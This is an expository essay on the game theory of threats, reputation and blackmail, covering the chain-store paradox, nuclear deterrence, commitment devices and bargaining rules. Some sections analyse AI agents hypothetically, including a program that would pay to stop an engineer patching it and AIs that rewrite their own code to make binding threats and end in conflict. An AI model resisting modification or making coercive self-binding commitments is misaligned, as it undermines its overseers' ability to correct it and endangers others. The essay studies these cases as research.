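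There is at least a limit to what the mechanic can demand this way, since the farmer can't lose more than his visits are worth to her. Someone who threatens to burn down her barn faces no such limit. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* likewise treats a threat to hurt someone as much more powerful than a threat to blow up a deal with them.

A causal agent pays in every case in the table if refusing would leave it worse off than paying the sum demanded. It may care whether it consented, but its past consent does not change the effects of refusing now. A predictor can predict this payment as easily as it can predict that the agent will honour a deal, so it can expect $100 from the agent without first offering anything.

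## The chain store: when a threat to retaliate will be carried out

A threat to do $150 worth of harm influences a causal agent only if the agent expects the threatener to carry it out. But retaliating usually leaves the retaliator worse off, so once the agent has refused, the retaliator may have no more reason to act than the lender who could only wreck the borrower's shop.

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a case in which this problem repeats, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986) sets it out in detail. A chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns. In each town, one local rival must decide whether to open a competing shop or use his money for something else. The rivals decide one after another, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the store can share the market with him or start a price war. The store and its rivals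 care only about profit.

| What happens in a town | Rival's profit | Store's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The rival enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

A price war costs the store 2, and each rival it scares off is worth 3, so fighting one entrant seems worthwhile if it keeps out even one later rival.

### From the last town back to the first

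In the twentieth town, the store has no later rivals to deter. If the rival enters, the store gets 0 from fighting and 2 from sharing, so it shares. The rival knows this and enters.

In the nineteenth town, the store would fight only to deter the last rival, but that rival will enter whatever happens. A price war would therefore cost the store 2 and gain it nothing, so it shares again. The nineteenth rival can work this out and also enters. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All twenty rivals enter, and the store earns 40.

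Suppose the store instead fights every entrant in the first seventeen towns and shares the last three. If the first seventeen rivals believe it will fight and stay out, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter and it fights them all, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, which is still more than the 40 it would earn by sharing all twenty towns. Selten called the conflict between this reasoning and the induction the chain-store paradox. He found no mistake in the induction, but expected well-informed people to ignore it.

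The induction relies on remarkable certainty. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the store had fought every rival so far, the next one would still be completely confident that the store would share the market.

A causal agent doesn't have to be that confident. Rosenthal proposed that each player assign probabilities to what the others will do later, as if facing a decision problem with no other players, which is how CDT already treats other people. Suppose the store thinks that a price war in the first town would make each of the nineteen later rivals a little more likely to stay out. The store gains 3 from each rival that stays out, so it makes up the 2 it loses by fighting if the war raises each rival's chance of staying out by 2/57, or about 3.5 percentage points. In the nineteenth town, a war would have to raise the last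 rival's chance by 67 points. The store's threat unravels completely only if the store is sure that fighting would influence no one.

### A series with no known end

The induction also needs a last town to start from. Milgrom and Roberts consider an endless series in which rivals stay out as long as the store has never shared, and all enter once it has. As with the farmer and her mechanic, let *d* be the fraction of its present value that the store gives to profit one town later. If a rival enters, fighting is at least as good as sharing when

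0 + 5*d* + 5*d*² + … ≥ 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …

The left side adds up to 5*d*/(1 − *d*) and the right side to 2/(1 − *d*), so the condition is *d* ≥ 0.4. In general, *d* must be at least the cost of fighting divided by the difference between the profits from an undisturbed monopoly and from a price war.

The series of towns can come to an end, as long as the store doesn't know in advance which town will be the last. Suppose the store doesn't discount future profit, but after each town there is only a 40 per cent chance that it will face another rival. Its threat is then just credible, even though it can expect only two-thirds of another town on average. The threat of a store that knows it has exactly nineteen towns left is not credible.

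Patience makes the threat possible but does not guarantee that it will work. Milgrom and Roberts show that in the endless series it is just as stable for every rival to enter and the store never to fight. If rivals would ignore a price war, the store has no reason to start one, and rivals have no reason to pay attention to a war they never expect to see. There are also infinitely many stable patterns in between. A causal store with *d* above 0.4 fights only if it believes rivals are watching its record.

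### A small chance of a tough store

Suppose there are again exactly twenty towns, but the rivals aren't sure what kind of store they face. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson 1982) models this uncertainty with two kinds of store. An *ordinary* store has the profits in the table, while a *tough* store prefers a price war to sharing. The store knows which kind it is. The rivals start with a small credence that it is tough and revise that credence as they watch what the store does. If the store shares even once, the rivals know it is ordinary, so the induction applies and every later rival enters.

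With Selten's profits, a rival who enters gains 1 if the store shares the market and loses 1 if it fights, so he enters only if he thinks the store is at least as likely to share as to fight. Kreps and Wilson prove that a rival with *n* towns left, counting his own, stays out if his credence that the store is tough is above (½)*ⁿ*.

Suppose the credence starts at 10 per cent. At the seventeenth town, four towns are left, including that one, and the threshold is 6.25 per cent, so the rival there stays out, as do all the earlier ones. At the eighteenth town the threshold is 12.5 per cent, and the rival enters. The threat protects seventeen of the store's twenty towns, even though the store is probably bluffing.

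The early rivals do better to stay out, because even an ordinary store would certainly fight the first one to enter. If it shared, it would make 2 now but reveal that it was ordinary, and would then make only 2 in each of the other nineteen towns, for a total of 40. If it fought, it would make nothing now but keep the next sixteen rivals out, which is worth 80, and it could expect 6 from the last three towns, for a total of 86.

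Near the end, the store has less to protect, and an ordinary store fights the eighteenth rival with probability one third if he enters. If it always fought, the next rival would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a war would prove that the store was tough, so an ordinary store would gain by bluffing. At one third, the total chance of a war is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4, so the eighteenth rival expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from entering, which is more than the 1 he would get by staying out.

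If the store does fight him, the credence that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4 = 25 per cent. The nineteenth rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and in Kreps and Wilson's solution he stays out two-thirds of the time. If he enters, an ordinary store again bluffs with probability one third. Another war would raise the credence to 50 per cent and make the last rival indifferent too. An ordinary store can expect a total of 91, the same as if it planned to fight in the first seventeen towns, but now each step is in its interest when the time comes to take it.

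Even if the initial doubt is only one in a thousand, the first eleven rivals stay out. Halving that credence exposes only about one more town to entry, so even a one-in-a-million doubt protects nearly all the towns if the series is long enough. But the store must also be patient, and Kreps and Wilson find a lower limit on how patient. With Selten's profits the limit is *d* = 0.4, as in the endless series. Below it, an ordinary store shares as soon as anyone enters.

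Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result without supposing that any store might enjoy a price war. Their rivals allow for a small chance that the store follows an automatic rule of fighting everyone. Milgrom and Roberts calculate how many rivals could challenge a store that really does follow this rule, if staying out is worth at least three-quarters as much to a rival as peaceful entry (counting a price war as zero). However many towns there are, at most four rivals would challenge it if they initially put the chance at one in a thousand, and at most fourteen if they put it at one in a billion.

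One reason for such a doubt, according to Milgrom and Roberts, is that the firm may have committed itself to fighting without its rivals' knowledge. A firm that has not bound itself can therefore profit from the possibility that it has. Kreps and Wilson, crediting Milgrom, add that every rival may even know that the store is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. The store will then fight to influence those who might still be in doubt.

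Milgrom and Roberts think something like this happens in business. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, price wars broke out with Maxwell House. They suggest that these price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City. Shipping companies once used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but Milgrom and Roberts admit it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to scare off later entrants.

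Reputation can also fail to prevent a fight. Kreps and Wilson consider a single rival who can enter again and again and who may prefer entering even when the store fights, so he has a reputation to build too. Both sides may keep up a losing price war, each hoping that the other will give in first, even when each is almost certainly bluffing. So a retaliator that deals repeatedly with the same agent may have to retaliate more than once.

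Trockel has a different objection to these solutions. Selten's rivals have no doubts about the store, so adding doubts changes the problem instead of solving it. He proposes that the store choose its response to each rival before the rival decides, and keep the plan hidden in a drawer. A rival can then believe that the plan is to fight, and stay out, without thinking that the store is irrational. Trockel argues that this describes Selten's situation just as well, since the plan matters only if the rival enters. But if a rival does enter, a causal store would decide again whether to follow the plan. The store would have to fight in the last town only if it could no longer change the plan, in which case it would have bound itself.

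### Binding the retaliator

*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) divides credible commitments to punish or reward into two kinds. The first are those that the committed party has an interest in carrying out, as in a long series of games. The second are binding commitments that nobody can revoke, such as money deposited with a notary or smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically when set conditions hold.

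Selten's store could deposit slightly more than 2 for each town, to be forfeited if it ever shares. Fighting would then be better than sharing even in the last town. If the rivals know about the deposit, they all stay out, and the store earns 100 and gets its deposit back. Before the first town, a store whose rivals are certain that it is ordinary would pay up to 60 for this. If the rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is tough, it would pay only up to 9, because its reputation already brings in 91. Binding is more useful to a store with a single town, which a 10 per cent doubt wouldn't protect at all. A deposit would raise that store's profit from 2 to 5.

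Nuclear deterrence raises the same issue with far more at stake. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. It would also kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy humanity. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he lists the conditions of what he calls a Special Deterrent Situation:

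- The agent probably has to intend to harm innocent people, if attacked, in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- This intention would very probably deter the offence.
- The harms are very large, and weighing them with their probabilities substantially favours having the intention.
- If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

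Kavka's last condition is about morality, so the paradox is that it may be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. If we replace the moral reasons with the agent's own preferences, it becomes rational to intend something that would be irrational to do.

Suppose a nation would lose 100 units in an attack and another 10 by retaliating. The chance of an attack is 50 per cent if the nation does not intend to retaliate and 1 per cent if it does. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 100 = 50 units without the intention and 0.01 × 110 = 1.1 units with it. But if an attack happens, retaliating increases the nation's loss from 100 to 110.

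The woman in the toxin puzzle knows that the afternoon when she is supposed to drink the toxin will come, whereas the nation will probably never have to carry out its intention to retaliate. This greatly reduces the expected harm of having the intention, but doesn't make it easier to form. A nation that follows causal decision theory knows that it would not retaliate if attacked, so, as in the toxin puzzle, it cannot intend to.

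It could instead build a machine that retaliates automatically, or hand the decision to officers who would want revenge. A machine makes the threat credible because nobody has to choose to carry it out, but it also responds to false alarms. Suppose there is a chance *f* that it will fire by mistake, and the nation would lose 1,000 units if it did. The machine is then worth building only if 1,000*f* is less than the 48.9 units that deterrence saves, so *f* must be below about 4.9 per cent.

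Philosophers disagree about whether carrying out the threat could be rational without such a machine. Dworkin (1985) reports in *Nuclear Intentions* that Kavka and David Lewis treat making a threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions. Gauthier had argued in 1984 that if it is rational to make the threat, carrying it out needs no further justification, and Dworkin takes the same view about whether it is permissible. But Gauthier's later test for plans does not require anyone to carry out a failed threat. A causal agent's justification for making the threat was an effect that can no longer happen once the threat has failed.

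In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis gives reasons why the intention to retaliate might not be worth having even before an attack. It may be too risky, unlikely to succeed, or damaging to relations between the two sides. There may also be better ways to dissuade the enemy, perhaps including some that don't require the intention. The chain store shows how this last possibility could work, since an ordinary store can deter rivals in the early towns if they have even a little doubt that it is ordinary. But the store has a long series of towns to protect, while a nation facing a single devastating attack may have no later attacks to deter.

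### Contracts that respond to contracts

A retaliator wants to bind itself to harming those who refuse and sparing everyone else. If two parties each want a commitment that depends on the other's, it may be impossible to keep both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so that no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

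They avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the resulting act. Each player chooses a *device*, such as a contract, a lawyer or a program. The device responds to the other player's device, and its rules must specify an act for every device it could meet. The devices are also *voluntary*, meaning that either player can decline to use one and play the original game, and the other player's device cannot predict what they will do.

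Their example is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with payoffs like those in a prisoner's dilemma. Both can hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each spouse and mutual aggression 1, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the aggressor 4. One spouse's payoffs are then:

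| Her choice | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | He cooperates without a lawyer | He is aggressive without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate without a lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Be aggressive without a lawyer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good for her as any other choice, whatever her husband does, and strictly better if he also hires one. If both do, each gets 3. The contract binds her both to cooperate with him and to punish him. If he hires a flexible lawyer, hers will cooperate even if she would still like to take advantage of him, and he knows that if he hires anyone else, her lawyer will be aggressive. As with the programs that read each other, causal agents can reach this result in a game they play only once.

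The theorem covers every game with two players and finitely many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that one set of voluntary devices is enough to make an equilibrium of any average payoffs the players could produce together, using a shared lottery if necessary, provided that each player gets at least as much as they could be held to by the other. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching devices alone. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*, and the best-known ones rely on repeating the game.

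The lottery matters in games where someone has to give way. In another of their examples, two players get 2 each if both fight. If one fights and the other gives way, the one who fights gets 10 and the other gets 0. No pair of fixed choices gives both players more than 2. If their devices jointly toss a fair coin to decide who gives way, each player's expected payoff is 5. If one player's device refuses to take part, the other player's device fights.

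In the chain store game with one town, a rival can always get 1 by staying out, and the store can always get at least 2 by sharing if he enters. The theorem therefore implies that, with suitable devices, the store's expected profit can be anything from 2 to 5. It is 5 if the store has bound itself to fight and the rival stays out, and 2 if the rival has bound himself to enter whatever the store does and the store shares. The theorem does not determine which outcome will occur. That may depend on who binds first, which is the main issue in blackmail.

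Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not exist in any natural form. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, using devices that are also abstract but can reveal this information when set conditions are met.

### What it costs a predictor to punish

Suppose a predictor provides a service that costs it $60 and bills the customer $100 afterwards. It serves only people it expects to pay. It can do $150 worth of harm to anyone who refuses to pay, but this costs the predictor $200, twice the unpaid bill.

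If the customers are causal agents and know that the seller will not retaliate if they refuse to pay, it serves nobody and earns nothing. If it visibly binds itself to retaliate, they will pay, though a few may still refuse, perhaps because they never heard about the threat.

Say that 99 per cent of the customers it serves turn out to pay. It has to punish one in a hundred, so the expected cost of punishment is

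0.01 × $200 = $2 per customer

It makes $40 on each customer who pays and loses $60 + $200 = $260 on each one who refuses. Its expected profit is therefore 0.99 × $40 − 0.01 × $260 = $37 per customer, so a causal predictor would pay up to $37 per customer in advance for a way to bind itself.

| Share of served customers who pay | Expected cost of punishment | Expected profit when bound |
|---|---|---|
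| 99.9% | $0.20 | $39.70 |
| 99% | $2 | $37 |
| 95% | $10 | $25 |
| 90% | $20 | $10 |
| 80% | $40 | −$20 |

Binding is worthwhile for this predictor as long as more than about 87 per cent of the customers it serves will pay. That share depends on how many applicants are payers as well as on how accurate the predictor is. Suppose it correctly identifies 99 per cent of both payers and refusers, but only one applicant in ten is a payer. Out of 1,000 applicants, it serves 99 payers and, by mistake, 9 refusers, so 8.3 per cent of the customers it serves will refuse to pay. The expected cost of punishment rises to about $16.67 per customer served.

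The customers also have to respond to the threat as the predictor expects. Ramírez and colleagues simulated players who learn from experience which choices they regret. In some games, these players did not always settle on the choices that backward induction predicts, and the party offering a binding contract would then sometimes have done better not to offer it. A predictor whose customers learn about its threat by trial and error may have to punish many of them before they start to pay.

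Suppose the predictor never bound itself, but the customers mistakenly believed that it had. Ninety-nine of them pay and one refuses. The predictor has already spent $60 on him. Punishing him would cost it $200 and would not recover the $60 or the $100. If no later customer will hear about it, a causal predictor does not punish him.

Once a customer has refused, punishing him costs the predictor the full $200. The average cost of $2 per customer was relevant only while the predictor was deciding whether to adopt the policy. At that point, its high accuracy meant there was only a 1 per cent chance that it would have to punish any given customer, and the policy would cause the other 99 to pay. Those 99 have now paid, and nothing the predictor does to the customer who refused can cause them to have done so.

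Customers who understand this won't pay an unbound predictor, so it will lose the $37 it could have made on each of them. If it can rewrite itself before it serves anyone, it can install Son-of-CDT and become a predictor that punishes, provided customers can see the change.

The predictor could also have a reason to punish if it expected more customers and they watched its record. Suppose that letting one refuser go unpunished would end its business, while punishing him would preserve the $37 it expects from each later customer. Spending $200 to punish him is then worthwhile if 37*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 200, which requires *d* to be at least about 0.84. Selten's store needed only 0.4, because a price war cost it less than it gained from a single rival who stayed out. The predictor needs more than five customers to recover the cost of one punishment.

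## Blackmail: when the other side can bind itself first

A predictor that has visibly bound itself to punish refusals can collect $100 from a causal agent, whether or not the agent owes it anything. Binding itself helps a blackmailer just as it helps a borrower or a hitchhiker. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong (2010) describes a model of this, which he credits to Yudkowsky. In the model, a countess has had an affair with a baron, who demands money and threatens to reveal the affair if she refuses. The scandal would hurt him as much as her.

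| | The countess pays | The countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The baron reveals the affair | Baron −90, countess −110 | Baron −100, countess −100 |
| The baron stays silent | Baron +10, countess −10 | Baron 0, countess 0 |

### Who binds first

Suppose first that neither can bind themselves. The countess decides whether to pay, and then the baron decides whether to talk. Talking would make him 100 worse off whether or not she has paid, so he stays silent. She foresees this and refuses to pay, and both end up with 0. He is in the same position as the lender who could only wreck the borrower's shop.

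Now let the baron bind himself before she decides, in a way that she can see. He can choose a response to each of her choices, which gives him four possible tactics:

| The baron's tactic | Her best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent whatever she does | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | Pay | +10 | −10 |

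Blackmail is the last tactic and the only one that makes the baron a profit. He never has to carry out the threat, because his victim pays. Armstrong points out that the baron could also promise to burn down his own palace if she refused, and with perfect foresight this promise would lose him nothing.

If the countess visibly binds herself to refuse before the baron has bound himself, he would get −100 from blackmailing her and 0 from staying silent, so he leaves her alone. If she waits until he has bound himself, she does better to pay, because she would lose 100 by refusing and only 10 by paying. A commenter on Armstrong's post writes, "Who precommits first wins", and adds that her commitment makes sense only if the baron knows about it before he announces his threat.

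The worst outcome is possible when each binds without knowing what the other has done. If he has bound himself to reveal and she has bound herself to refuse, both lose 100. Let *r* be the baron's credence that she is already bound. Binding himself gains him 10 if she isn't and costs him 100 if she is, so it is worthwhile when

10(1 − *r*) > 100*r*

which means when *r* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If he demanded 99 instead of 10, an unbound countess would still pay, and he could accept almost an even chance that she was bound. The palace now matters too. If carrying out the threat would cost him 1,000, he should make a demand for 10 only if *r* is below about 1 per cent.

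The countess has no reason to bind herself in secret, because doing so gains her nothing if no threat comes and leaves her 90 worse off if one does.

Armstrong uses Yudkowsky's phrase "superior epistemic vantage" for the baron's position when he binds himself first. The baron works out how the countess would respond to each of his tactics, while she has to treat his tactic as a fixed fact. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage. Its rule for filling the box depends on the agent's choice, and the agent can't reply with a rule that depends on the predictor's. Two people can't both have this advantage over each other, but a third person can have it over the blackmailer. Armstrong imagines that the countess's brother, an archduke, promises to shoot the baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair. If the threat is credible, the baron stays silent, and the countess is safe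 without having bound herself.

### A blackmailer with a copy of the code

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a similar threat against a computer program that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of the program's code, from which he can perfectly predict what it will do. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both him and the program at least $150 million. Once he releases it, only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. He is very cautious, and will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay.

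The researcher doesn't need the will to carry out his threat, because the virus will activate by itself. Once it is out, the program loses $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so a causal program pays. He can read this in the code, so he releases the virus. (Even a researcher who cared only about his average winnings would need to think the program more than 60 per cent likely to pay, since he gains 100 if it does and loses 150 if it doesn't.)

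Binding solves this version if the program binds itself to refuse before the researcher steals a copy of its code. He will then see from the code that it would refuse, and won't blackmail it. A causal program that expects the theft would pay up to $100 million to be bound before it happens.

Soares and Fallenstein then change one detail and call the result *retro blackmail*. The researcher has a copy of the program's original code. After he obtains it, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program gets a chance to modify itself. He knows about this chance, so he works out from the original code whether the program will bind itself to refuse.

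Let *c* be the program's credence that he will release the virus. Modifying itself now can't change the copy he is studying, so CDT keeps *c* the same for both options:

- If it binds itself to refuse, it expects to lose $150 million × *c*.
- If it stays unbound, it expects to lose $100 million × *c*.

Staying unbound is better by $50 million × *c*, so a causal program does not bind itself. The researcher deduces this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the original code would have bound itself when given the chance, he would have deduced that instead, and the program would have lost nothing.

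The program might even pay to remain vulnerable. Suppose an engineer is about to install a patch that would make it refuse all blackmail. If the program is certain that its copy would avoid the patch, it expects the virus to come anyway. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would then pay $49 million to stop the engineer. Including the blackmail payment, it would lose $149 million instead of $150 million. If it thought the virus had only a 10 per cent chance of coming, it would pay just under $5 million.

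### Why an earlier chance need not help

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent could influence Friday's forecast by signing a contract on Thursday. But modifying itself early, even years before anyone steals its code, won't protect the program if future blackmailers will work from an archived copy of the original code, because the modification doesn't change that copy.

Soares and Fallenstein describe how a causal program would reason. If the copy would bind itself to refuse, blackmailers will stay away whatever the program does now. If the copy wouldn't, the blackmail will come, and the program will be better off free to pay. So the program never binds itself against this kind of blackmail, however early it gets the chance. An early chance helps only if the blackmailer will read the code after the act of binding has changed it.

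Son-of-CDT has the same weakness, because a causal agent designs it to handle predictions based on later evidence. Policy-CDT doesn't help either if it looks for a plan the program would have bound itself to during its own life, because there was no such plan. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the program needs a theory that, like functional decision theory, treats its own decision and the copy's as the output of one algorithm. Under such a theory, if the program binds itself, the copy does too, and the researcher stays away.

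Neal's argument about simulations gives a causal program another way to avoid blackmail if the researcher makes his prediction by running the original code. A program considering whether to bind itself may then be the copy he is running. If it is, binding itself causes him to leave the real program alone, which saves at least $100 million. If it is the real program, binding itself costs at most $50 million. A program that cares about the real one's money should therefore bind itself if it thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of being the copy. This doesn't protect it from a researcher who can analyse the code without running it.

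CDT does protect the program from a trick that works on evidential agents. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the program $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then asks for $100 million if there is none and he predicts that the program will pay, or if there is one and he predicts that it will refuse. He explains all this in his letter.

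An evidential program that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A causal program refuses, because whether there is a scandal is already settled and paying can't change that. On average, a program that would pay loses $100.2 million, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. The researcher hasn't threatened anything, so refusing has no bad effects. A causal agent is vulnerable to blackmail only when the blackmailer has arranged for refusal to cause harm.

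### Races to commit

If the side that binds itself first wins, each side has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this rush could be disastrous for *consequentialists*, his term for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore whether someone's past misconduct created their present options. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves. A causal decision theorist who cares only about outcomes fits this description.

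Reputation usually restrains such agents. As Kokotajlo says, even a consequentialist won't hand over its lunch money to a bully if it thinks this will invite much more bullying later. He worries about cases in which the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too weak, for this to matter.

Who is first in such a race depends mostly on what each agent knows when it commits, rather than on when it does so. Each agent learns about the others in its own order, and can respond only to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that binds itself before learning of another's commitment can't give way to it afterwards. Ignorance is therefore an advantage, and each agent has a reason to commit before it learns much about the other.

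Suppose two parties have to divide $10 and get nothing if they can't agree. If neither binds itself, they take $5 each. Before it knows what the other has done, either party can bind itself to accept no less than $8. A party that waits and finds the other bound accepts $2. Let *x* be the chance that the other party binds itself without looking.

- Binding is worth 8(1 − *x*) dollars.
- Waiting is worth 5(1 − *x*) + 2*x* dollars.

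Binding is better as long as *x* is below 60 per cent. If each party thinks the other is as likely to bind as not, binding has an expected value of $4 and waiting $3.50, so both bind and get nothing. They would be better off if both waited, but a party that waits gives the other the chance to bind first.

The same thing can happen to parties that only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial intelligences that bind themselves early on to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they go to war.

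The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can disagree. For example, two parties might have $100 to divide, but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could gain, which is $100 for the first and $50 for the second, so the first gets about $66.67 and the second about $33.33. If each has bound itself to insist on what it believes is its fair share, the first on $66.67 and the second on $50, there isn't enough money to satisfy both.

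An agent can't avoid the race to bind itself first by reasoning as if it had already won. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, discusses two drivers in a game of chicken. Each may reasonably think, "If I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to", because they may both know what a rational driver does. It doesn't follow that if the driver *were* to drive straight on, the other would expect it and swerve. Only the second claim would justify driving on, and two drivers who both rely on it will crash. Throwing the steering wheel out of the window helps a causal agent because it makes the second claim true, provided the other driver sees it in time.

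Letting the parties read each other's code doesn't settle who comes first either. Gibbard gives the example of a clapping game played by girls in Ghana, in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other and the other tries to avoid a match. If two robots played it and each could see the other's program, at least one would fail to predict its opponent in time to respond, despite having complete information about it.

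Kokotajlo argues that a program could commit itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, and could prove to others that it had done so. He offers this as a reason why programs' threats might end in ruin even though most people's threats don't. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

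### Agreeing slightly less than five times in six

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose he and another party have $10 to divide, and he thinks $5 each is fair. The other demands $6 and threatens to leave both of them with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than

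5/6 × $6 = $5

to the person making it, who would have done at least as well by asking for $5. It makes no difference how early the other party committed to demanding $6. The same rule covers any larger demand. For a demand of *D* dollars, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/*D*.

| Demand | Chance of agreement, just below | Demander expects, just below | Responder expects, about |
|---|---|---|---|
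| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

*Probabilistic Negotiation* suggests lowering the chance of acceptance a little further as the demand becomes more unfair, so that asking for $7 is worse for the other side than asking for $6. The responder refuses only often enough to make the unfair demand unprofitable, because the other side may have made an honest mistake about what is fair. The paper stresses that the rule is not meant as retaliation.

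This gentleness is useful when two parties disagree in good faith. In the $100 case, the second party could accept the first's demand for $66.67 slightly less than 75 per cent of the time, and they would avoid a fight whenever it did. But they would still lose about a quarter of the money on average, and the second party would expect only about $25, when it could have had $33.33 by always giving in.

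A causal agent can't follow the rule without binding itself. Once the other party has demanded $6, agreeing gets the agent $4 and refusing gets it nothing, so it agrees every time. To gain from the rule, it would have to hand the decision to a device that refuses with the right probability, and the other party would have to know about the device before choosing what to demand.

### When the other side takes no notice

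The rule protects the responder if the other party takes it into account when choosing its demand. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident that it will. To avoid being exploited, the responder has made its own policy independent of the other party's commitments. The other party may do the same, expecting most people to give in to a demand that plainly won't change. If it has bound itself to demand $8 from everyone, the rule doesn't reduce the demand and only lowers the responder's expected share from $2 to $1.25.

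How much this matters depends on whom the agent meets. Suppose a fraction *m* of the parties it deals with demand $8 whatever they know about it, while the rest demand $8 from someone who always gives in and $5 from someone who follows the rule. An agent that always gives in gets $2 each time. One that is visibly bound to the rule gets about 5(1 − *m*) + 1.25*m* dollars on average, which is more than $2 as long as *m* is below 80 per cent. So binding itself to the rule can raise a causal agent's expected payoff even if many others are stubborn, though the agent will sometimes get nothing.

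The rule would work without this gamble if nearly all capable agents adopted it and agreed on what was fair. DiGiovanni doubts that they will. Agents may have to bargain before they are very capable. They may also have learned from dealing with different people, so an approach that worked well for one may have worked badly for another. Even two agents with the same decision theory may model the situation differently. He argues that if two agents ignore what they know of each other's demands when choosing their policies, they are back in a game of chicken, where each has a reason to hold to its demand if it expects the other to give in.

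Yudkowsky has also proposed a procedure for parties who disagree about fairness. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side, and prepares a series of fallback offers, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. Unless someone's idea of fairness is extreme, the two series should meet. Neither side can profit by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, because each further concession by the other side leaves it slightly worse off.

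DiGiovanni replies that a party may prefer to stay out of this procedure. Someone who expects the other side to back down from a fight may worry that once both have agreed to the procedure, the other side will feel safe enough to demand more. The other side could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but it would be hard for anyone to check whether it had kept that promise.

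### Binding early, late or conditionally

The countess gains by binding herself early if most blackmailers will notice. Let *u* be the fraction of them who would threaten her anyway, because they haven't heard about her commitment or don't care. Being bound saves her 10 against each of the others and costs her an extra 90 against these. It is therefore worthwhile only when

10(1 − *u*) > 90*u*

so *u* must be below 10 per cent.

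If she binds herself to refuse only some of the time, the commitment is worthwhile at higher values of *u*. The baron gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if she refuses, so a chance of refusal slightly above 1 in 11 is enough to deter him. If a blackmailer threatens her anyway, she loses about 18 on average instead of 100, which makes the commitment worthwhile as long as *u* is below about 55 per cent. She has to commit to refusing larger demands more often, and deterring a demand for 99 means refusing about half the time. Refusing only some of the time deters the baron only because the scandal would hurt him too. A stranger who could reveal the affair without hurting himself would profit from any chance of payment, so she would have to refuse him every time.

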